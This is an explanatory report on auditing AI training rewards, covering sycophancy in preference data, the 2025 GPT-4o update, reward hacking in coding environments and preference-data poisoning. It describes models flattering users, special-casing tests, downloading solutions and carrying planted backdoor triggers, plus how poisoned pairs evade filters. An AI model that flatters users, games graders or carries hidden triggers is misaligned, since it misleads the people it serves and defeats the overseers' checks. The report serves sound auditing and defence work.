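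Annotators tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, but the most common result in every dataset was a tie. Much of this preference was also for agreeing with users who were right. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gap shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a valid claim without good reason, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena. Some of the apparent preference for flattery there may be a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

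In Chatbot Arena, when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 23.4 points. The overall gap on the site grew with the potential harm from wrongly agreeing, from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points as the stakes rose.

The −2.3 for Community Alignment is weaker evidence that its annotators resist such claims. The researchers report every category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about 14 points. A gap of +23.4 would still exceed that margin, but −2.3 could easily be chance.

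The researchers suggest that the projects' results differ partly because they collected labels in different ways. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The projects also gave people different answers to choose from, and an auditor can't tell from the results alone how much each factor matters.

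### How an average can mislead

An overall gap in favour of agreement can suggest a problem that doesn't exist. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 pairs, with the user right in 900 and wrong in 100. If annotators favour agreement by 12 points when the user is right and correction by 10 points when the user is wrong, the overall gap is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10 = +9.8 points. That is close to the figures for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, yet the annotators in this example behave as a developer would want.

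The average can also hide a problem. If 90% of users are right, with a gap of −1 point for them and +25 for users who are wrong, the average is −0.9 + 2.5 = +1.6 points. That looks as harmless as Community Alignment's +1.5, although these labels strongly reward agreement with false claims. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap separately for right and wrong users, and check that the data include enough wrong users to measure theirs.

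Even labels that reward agreement only where it is appropriate could lead a model to agree too much. If users are right in most pairs, a reward model may learn the simpler rule that agreement is good and apply it to users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train any model on the labels they audited. Their results weaken the claim that annotators generally reward flattery, but don't show how much sycophancy these datasets produce.

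A model can also become sycophantic when the preference labels don't favor agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. DPO training raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. The researchers traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers, because the model that wrote many of the chosen answers was much more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. An auditor who only compared how agreeable the two answers in each pair were would not have found the problem.

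### Rubrics that ask for agreement

When an AI judge supplies the reward, its written instructions may call for agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for ordinary good qualities, such as empathy or courtesy, could make a model more sycophantic.

The researchers deliberately looked for values that would encourage sycophancy if a judge overemphasised them. They started with about 3,600 values from a catalogue based on real conversations with AI and had a language model rate this risk for each one. For each of the 200 most promising candidates, the model then read 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic answer and an appropriate one, and predicted which answer a judge who overemphasised that value would prefer. The researchers selected 20 values from those for which the model most often predicted the sycophantic answer, including supportiveness, mentorship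 and social harmony.

Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubrics don't use the word either, but some describe the behaviour. The one for social harmony favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each rubric has a counterpart that puts the opposite quality first, which for social harmony is willingness to disagree and correct.

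The researchers used each of the 40 rubrics to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for 1,000 steps. The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Here the model wrote eight answers, an AI judge scored each from 1 to 5 under the rubric, and the researchers rescaled the scores to rewards between 0 and 1. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

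advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a slight bias in the judge a large effect. Suppose seven answers score 3 and one, which flatters the user a little more, scores 4. The flattering answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Its advantage would be the same if it had scored 5, because its lead and the standard deviation would both have doubled. If the answers are otherwise equally good, even a mild preference for agreement can determine which one the model learns from.

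The team tested the trained models on 3,328 new messages in which users made doubtful claims. Models trained with the 20 selected rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts. The gap of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it was positive for all 20 values. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training ended. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

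About a third of the average gap came from the counterparts, many of which explicitly rewarded correction. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so emphasising the selected values added about two points. In another experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others, such as clinical precision. The results show that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often rubrics used in practice do so. They come from one small model and one training method, and a larger model might react differently.

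Rubrics are at least easy to audit for this fault. Anyone who knows that the developer wants honest answers will see the conflict when they read the social harmony rubric. If a rubric's wording is less obvious, the auditor can give the judge pairs of answers to users who are wrong, with one answer agreeing and the other correcting the user, and count how often the judge picks the one that agrees. The test should also include users who are right, to catch rubrics that reward constant contradiction.

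### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed model involved a mix of reward signals. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

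The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

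Two changes to the reward can each leave corrections ahead of flattery when tested separately, but put flattery ahead when combined. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a correction 0.4 more reward than a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal gives the flattering answer 1.0 more. If the developer weights the primary signal at 80% and the thumbs signal at 20%, the correction still leads by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.12. A second change, tested without the thumbs signal, halves the correction's lead on the primary signal to 0.2, so the correction leads in that test too. With both changes, the result is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.04, and training begins to favour flattery.

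OpenAI has not published the real weights or an experiment that isolates each change, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. Its earlier statement about the same update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), emphasized short-term feedback, which the company said it had weighted too much. Staff gave the New York Times a similar account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that teams at the company concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

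Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests with a small share of users, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

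### Which checks might have caught it

A sycophancy test on the finished model was the most obvious missing check. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Sharma and colleagues had published theirs in 2023. The choice of test would have mattered, because a test of whether the model abandons correct answers could have missed a version that stayed accurate but praised every business idea. The test that compares feedback on work users did or didn't claim as their own is closer to what went wrong.

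An audit of the reward signals could have given OpenAI an earlier warning. The company could have compared how often users gave a thumbs-up to answers that agreed with them and to answers that corrected them, in conversations where they made false claims or described bad plans. It could also have scored pairs of such answers with the full combination of signals, as Shapira and colleagues did with single reward models. In the invented calculation above, only testing the combination reveals the problem.

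Other checks would have helped little. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so reading it would have revealed no fault. People who click a thumbs-up button don't follow annotation guidelines, so there were none to check. Consistency tests wouldn't have helped much either, because someone may enjoy flattery every time.

The A/B tests had a similar weakness, because they measured whether users liked the model, which was also what the new signal rewarded. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, but only if OpenAI measures more than how many users return. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI later withdrew.

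An audit of training signals would also have missed anything that happened while the model was in use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In a later test of something similar, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by seven percentage points on average, and in GPT-4o from about 28% to 46%. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. These profiles were tidier than real memories, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use, but a developer should test a model with memory switched on.

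A sycophancy test also needs a fixed standard, because the previous release may also be sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was too flattering as well. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

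## How can an auditor find out what a reward signal favours?

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the mentions didn't yet look alarming. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI investigated again and traced the habit to a reward signal.

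### Tracing the goblins

The mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the overall average, while the rate for all other responses was 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

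The standing instructions for Nerdy asked for a "playful use of language", which explained some of this. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and, for each task, compare the rewards of those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of those that didn't. The signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

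Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblin answers scored higher only because they came from tasks that earn high rewards. The goblin answers may still have been livelier in other ways that the signal rewarded. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference or the number of datasets. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favouring creatures. If creature words made no difference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favour creatures only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

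This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same model produces every personality, so a habit it learns in one can appear in the others. An auditor who checked only the rewards for ordinary conversations could have missed the cause.

The habit could also return through supervised fine-tuning, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI found goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

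OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

### How a small bias grows

A reward signal can fill a model's answers with mentions of goblins even if it favours them only slightly. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, makes this effect easy to calculate. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are good, 5% mention a goblin, and whether an answer mentions a goblin is unrelated to whether it is good. A good answer scores 1, a poor one scores 0, and mentioning a goblin adds 0.01.

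The highest-scoring type is a good answer with a goblin, which makes up 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of answers. If at least one of the N answers is of this type, it wins. A goblin can otherwise win only if all N answers are poor and at least one of them has a goblin. The chance that the winner mentions a goblin is therefore:

(1 − 0.985^N) + (0.70^N − 0.665^N)

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that the winner mentions a goblin |
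|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 16 | 22% |
| 64 | 62% |
| 256 | 98% |

A bonus of 0.5 would give the same results as one of 0.01, because either affects the ranking only when answers are otherwise tied. Ties are common when a test suite awards 0 or 1, or when an AI judge gives whole-number scores.

If quality scores vary continuously, the size of the bonus matters more. With normally distributed scores and a bonus of a tenth of a standard deviation, drawing 64 answers would only raise the share of goblins from 5% to about 6%. An auditor should therefore compare any bias with the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt.

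Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect than a single round of selection, because each update makes the favoured answers more common in the next batch. GRPO can strengthen this effect by rescaling the rewards. Optimisation can amplify a bias even when the reward model is unbiased (see the next section).

### Changing one feature at a time

OpenAI compared answers that happened to differ in their use of creature words. An auditor can test a reward signal more directly with a counterfactual pair, two answers that are as alike as possible except for one feature. If an answer describes a software fault as "a little goblin in your code", the auditor can change this to "a small error in your code" and score both versions. If the reward consistently drops across many such pairs, the signal favours the goblin phrase. The test works on any reward model the auditor can run, even without access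 to its training data.

Changing only one feature is hard. Removing the goblin also makes the answer less playful, so the auditor needs a third version with an equally playful image, such as a mischievous sock. Language models usually write the alternative versions, and they may also fix grammar or smooth the style. In 2024, David Reber and colleagues developed a remedy in which the model rewrites the answer twice, first removing the feature and then putting it back. The auditor compares the two rewrites, which should both contain the model's unintended changes.

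The auditor also has to decide which features to test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest them. It reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes specific behaviours that might explain the higher score. Each proposal then has to pass a two-way test:

- ADD: another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, and the reward should rise.
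- REMOVE: it removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, and the reward should fall.

To keep the edits small, a language model first finds short phrases in each answer that show the behaviour, and the rewriter bases its changes on them. The researchers discard proposals that fit both answers equally well.

One of their examples shows why testing in both directions is useful. The prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed behaviour was answering directly before giving context. ADD put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled answer, and its reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The original answer had suggested that cattle have wings, so the edit also made it more accurate. REMOVE moved the statement that cattle can't fly from the beginning of a correct answer to the end, and the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This is better evidence about directness because the answer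 stayed correct. AI judges rated the method's rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average, but a high rating doesn't guarantee that only one feature changed.

He and colleagues first trained the explainer on 4,825 examples labelled by GPT-4o. They then had it propose explanations for 4,000 more pairs, ran the two-way test on them, and used DPO to raise the probability of explanations that passed relative to those that failed. Training the smaller versions took about three and a half hours on one A100 graphics processor, and thousands of rewrites by a commercial model added to the cost. An auditor would have to repeat this training for each reward model, because the explainer learns from that model's scores.

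The table shows how often explanations passed both tests on 300 new pairs for each reward model. The fixed list is an earlier method that chooses from general attributes, such as clarity. The last column is for the smallest explainer.

| Reward model | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 23% | 35% | 41% |
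| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43% |

Most explanations still failed at least one of the two tests, even though any change in the right direction counted as a pass, however small. Edits that moved rewards at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. Auditors should treat the explainer's output as a list of suspicions and look at the size of each change.

To find biases, the researchers examined 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. Where the reward model's preferences differed from people's, they kept the explanations that passed both tests and grouped them into six types. They illustrated these with a question about a model's expected accuracy, to which the plain answer was "You can expect around 70% accuracy". The reward model tended to favour versions that added padding, used more formal language, repeated the user's details, mentioned related topics, replaced "can" with "should",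 or added an unsupported "roughly 80–90% confidence".

The researchers then added these habits to rejected answers and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of susceptibility to superficial features, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on finding the biases. On JudgeBiasBench, which also tests for such biases, ordinary data raised the score by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the altered data.

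Newer and stronger reward models have similar faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality ones and found that they were still biased with respect to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in certain positions. The simpler biases could be reduced with little labelled data by adjusting the reward model's internal representations.

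### Reward models with readable parts

A developer can also build a reward model whose score is easier to take apart. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model. WIMHF uses the same kind of network to describe how two answers in a dataset differ, but here its features determine the reward:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

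Each z is the strength of one feature in the answer, and each w is the weight the reward model has learned for that feature. An inactive feature contributes nothing. An auditor can therefore list every active feature and calculate exactly how much each one added to or subtracted from the score.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text, using the internal state of a Llama 3 model at the end of each sentence. They attached it halfway through the model, discarded the later layers, and trained the earlier layers and the weight on each feature using a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. GPT-4o named features based on passages that activated them. A feature named "harmful actions and advice" had a negative weight, and one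 named "ethical considerations" had a positive weight.

The arithmetic is exact, but the feature names are less reliable. One passage that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask". If the feature also responds to polite endings, some of the reward attributed to ethics may be for courtesy. An auditor should check these names before relying on them, as with WIMHF's feature names.

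Changing a feature's weight changes what the model rewards. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the rewards for preferred answers to safety questions rose, while other rewards changed little.

This design didn't make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The main drawback for an auditor is that the method explains only reward models built this way. If a developer has already trained a policy with an ordinary reward model, a readable replacement may have different biases from the original.

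### Which training pairs contributed

Once an auditor knows what a signal favours, they need to find the training data responsible. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but no single word identifies a tendency to agree with stereotypes. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, which is impractical for a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

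Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapted a cheaper method, influence functions, to the stages of RLHF. The influence of training example i on test example j is:

influence(i, j) = −∇L(j)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If the gradients for a training example and a test example point in similar directions, learning from the training example will usually also reduce the loss on the test example. H, the Hessian matrix, corrects for how the parameters affect the loss in combination. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to calculate, so the researchers used an approximation called DataInf, which still requires a gradient for every training pair.

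The test examples compare what the model wrote before and after a training stage. If a training pair has a negative influence, giving it more weight would make the new behaviour more likely. The researchers reverse the sign and divide by the largest absolute value, which gives each pair a contribution score between −1 and 1. They use a different loss for each stage. For reinforcement learning, they use the reward model's loss, so the scores explain the reward model and only indirectly the policy.

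Li and colleagues applied this to four models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. After training, the models agreed with over 80% of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. In one pair the researchers examined, a user asked whether blonde people really are dumb, and neither answer plainly said no.

The researchers chose such pairs by hand because they looked harmful, and the contribution scores mostly matched their expectations. This agreement is weaker evidence than removing the highest-scoring pairs, retraining, and checking whether the behaviour fades. Average scores for whole datasets ranged from about −0.02 to 0.12 for the two largest models, but a low average can mean that a few pairs had most of the influence. An auditor should look at the highest-scoring pairs before concluding that a dataset had little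 effect.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

An outside auditor who has neither the reward model nor the preference data can use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a model's answers to a reward that could have produced them. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a model that stops swearing may have been trained to be polite, to avoid certain words, or to write shorter answers.

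Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with this by estimating a range of plausible rewards. They tested the method on a case where they knew the true reward. Using a toxicity classifier as the reward, they trained six small models with between 70 million and about 1 billion parameters to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward by comparing each trained model's completions with those of the original. For each prompt, they assumed that the trained model's completion had the higher reward:

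P(trained preferred to original) = sigmoid(α · θ · (φ(trained) − φ(original)))

Here φ is a list of numbers representing the text, θ holds the unknown weight of each number, and α is a fixed scale. The method estimates a probability distribution over θ rather than a single best value, and this distribution is wide if many rewards fit the data. The researchers divided the pairs into five rounds and used each round's result as the starting point for the next, and the distribution narrowed every time. Fitting it takes little compute because it involves only a linear formula.

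The most convincing test was to retrain the original model with the inferred reward. With the first-round estimate, the model exploited errors in the reward by repeating itself, drifting off topic and leaving sentences unfinished. With estimates from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. A reward that predicts past behaviour well can therefore still be unsafe to train on.

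Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of the inferred reward and how much a text differed from the training texts. Some of this correlation follows from the method, because uncertainty in a linear model grows with distance from the average text whatever the labels are. The correlation therefore isn't strong evidence that the uncertainty is higher when the inferred reward is wrong.

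The method needs answers from the model before and after training, which companies rarely offer. The researchers tested it only on small models, with 20-token completions and a single known objective. It could also mislead an auditor about the goblins. ChatGPT mentioned them more often in ordinary answers after training, so an auditor working backwards would wrongly infer that OpenAI had rewarded goblins in ordinary conversation, where that reward never applied.

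### Auditing graders and training environments

When an automatic check supplies the reward, the auditor has to examine software. A training environment consists of tasks, the files and tools a model can use, and a grader that scores the result. If the grader is flawed, the model may learn to earn rewards without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, give an unusually full account of looking for such flaws. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model in 147 environments, with up to nine copies working together on each task. Every one to three days, the team audited between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions. It ran four kinds of checks:

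- impossible events, such as a session with two final results;
- sessions lost to software errors;
- suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from the original project;
- suspicious scores, such as many sessions ending with exactly the same number.

For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, the team also reconstructed what the model had built and checked what it really did. Over the training run, it made 305 fixes to 114 code repositories.

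The most common fault was a leaked answer. In 60 of the 147 environments, the model received some form of the reference solution, often through feedback or error messages. One environment listed the hidden tests by name after every failed submission.

When sessions got identical scores, the grader was usually rewarding a constant answer. In one task, the model had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions got exactly that score. In another task, the model had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible compilation tests expected failure. The three top sessions got most of their points from a driver that always failed.

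Youden's J, a formula from medical testing, removes this advantage:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin also scores 0 on average. Zarov and colleagues also wrote permanent tests to check that trivial answers, such as empty or constant ones, score about 0.

Closing one loophole often led the model to another. In OpenSWE, a set of programming tasks, the team deleted the project history that contained the solutions. In a later audit, the model had downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

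A compiler-writing task had a subtler flaw. One session ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. This scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The grader already renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch such tables, but neither change affected this one. Deeper changes to the test programs made it fail 98.6% of the time.

Other developers look for loopholes before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two Chinese models, describes how an AI agent repeatedly attacked the training environments while developers repaired them. During training, a grader gave confirmed hacks no reward, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of sessions. That figure excludes hacks the grader missed. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) also describes removing confirmed hacks from the training data, with the option to flag suspicious cases for further review.

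Outsiders can audit public environments too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined programming tasks in which a model tries to fix a reported bug and earns a reward if its code passes the tests. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs, Rajan had a language model write code that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. He then ran each attempt alongside the project's own solution to see whether they behaved differently.

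With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted such a fix, compared with an average of 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Such rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, so auditors should state which model they used and repeat the attack as models improve.

Rajan also checked fixes that had already been used to train an open coding model. Of 873 fixes that had passed their tests, 169 behaved differently from the reference solution in a situation described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these to be wrong (6.9% of the 873), and other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. One fix checked for the exact input used in the test and handled it as a special case. The programs for comparing behaviour cost only about $46 in API fees for this dataset.

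AI-written repairs also need checking. When a language model wrote new tests to block the false fixes, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the correct solution. After Rajan removed those tests, an AI judge claimed in 42 cases that a test would block a particular false fix, and it was wrong in 16 of them. Running the code is more reliable than asking a model.

Automated attack and repair can still help. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes one agent that searches for exploits while another patches the grader. On KernelBench, whose tasks involve writing fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, which has more varied tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. Anthropic reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and says it has renewed its efforts to fix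 or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

A grader can also receive information it was not meant to judge. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers try not to reward this text directly, because a model could learn to leave bad intentions out of it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included reasons to think it was still useful to monitor the reasoning.

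Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company disclosed that about 8% of the reasoning texts in training for Claude Mythos had been exposed to the reward function. The same error had affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. A correct rubric and a sound grader would not have prevented it, because the fault was in the software that passed text to the grader. An auditor can catch this kind of error by inserting a unique marker into the reasoning in a test run and searching for it in everything the grader receives.

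## Can an audit detect manipulated preference data?

An audit can catch crude manipulation, such as thousands of altered answers that mention the same brand, but current tests miss most of the subtler kinds. An attacker can choose changes that look like honest differences of opinion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences have no correct answer to check against, so an auditor may mistake a poisoned label for an unusual taste.

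Dishonest annotators or suppliers can manipulate preference data, as can outsiders who submit misleading feedback. The model in training can also skew the data through the answers it writes, even if every annotator is honest.

### How little altered data is enough

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF by adding the sentence "What do you think?" to the prompt and having a language model work a name, such as Tesla, into the chosen answer. They wanted to create a backdoor, so that the trained model would mention the name when a prompt contained that sentence and behave normally otherwise.

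Averaged over four names and topics, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 series, the effect grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like unpoisoned ones, so an auditor who used only ordinary test prompts would have found nothing.

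Blocking the exact trigger may not help either. In another experiment, the researchers poisoned prompts labelled with the years 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for these years, but it also fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, which never appeared in training.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For Qwen-1.5-14B, they fitted this formula to the frequency f of Tesla mentions at a poisoned share r:

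log f = 153.99r − 7.36

If the logarithm is natural, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.7. When 0.1% of the data is poisoned, the formula predicts an increase of only about a sixth, from a starting rate below 0.1%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that even minimal poisoning can change a model substantially.

Other attacks have succeeded with less data. Wu and colleagues achieved nearly 100% success by flipping 0.3% of the labels in safety data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They had the narrower goal of making the reward model favour a particular set of target answers, and they chose the flips that best served it. *SAFER* (2025) cites another experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of pairs was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO.

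Newer results don't show a consistent threshold. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs made the intended behaviour more common in both models tested, but the learned preference carried over only partly to their written answers. By contrast, *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that poisoning 8% of the pairs gave success rates of about 67% and 80% on two tasks for a model that handles images and text.

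*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker can sometimes rework a set of flipped labels so that fewer flips produce the same reward function. An auditor therefore can't treat a small number of suspicious labels as harmless.

### Why altered pairs pass ordinary checks

In the Tesla attack, the labels are still correct. A separate reward model scored the altered answers 59.5 on average, compared with 60.6 for the originals and 55.3 for the rejected answers. A filter that uses reward models to check whether the chosen answer is better would usually approve these pairs.

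Flipped labels can be just as hard to notice. For a second attack, Fu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked pairs of answers that were about equally good overall but differed in one quality, then labelled the answer that was worse in that quality as chosen. In the attack on helpfulness, the answers' overall scores averaged 14.35 and 14.15, while their helpfulness scores averaged 4.34 and 2.43. Someone who compared the answers as a whole would see little difference between them.

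The reward model's accuracy also reveals little about manipulation. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned reward models predicted clean preference pairs about as well as unpoisoned ones.

Some filters discard the examples with the highest loss, meaning those a model predicts least accurately. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack designed to evade such filters. It flips 5% of the labels to favour longer answers, but avoids pairs whose answers a clean reward model scores very differently. Discarding the 5% of examples with the highest loss weakened the attack, but also made the trained model less safe. Wu and colleagues tried several defences designed for other kinds of poisoning, but their attack on the safety data remained nearly 100% effective.

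### What outlier tests find

An outlier test scores each preference pair by how unusual it is and flags pairs that score above a threshold. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tried this on poisoned preference pairs for an image generator. The best detectors, which used reward scores, had AUCs of 0.657 and 0.670, where guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, they flagged at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

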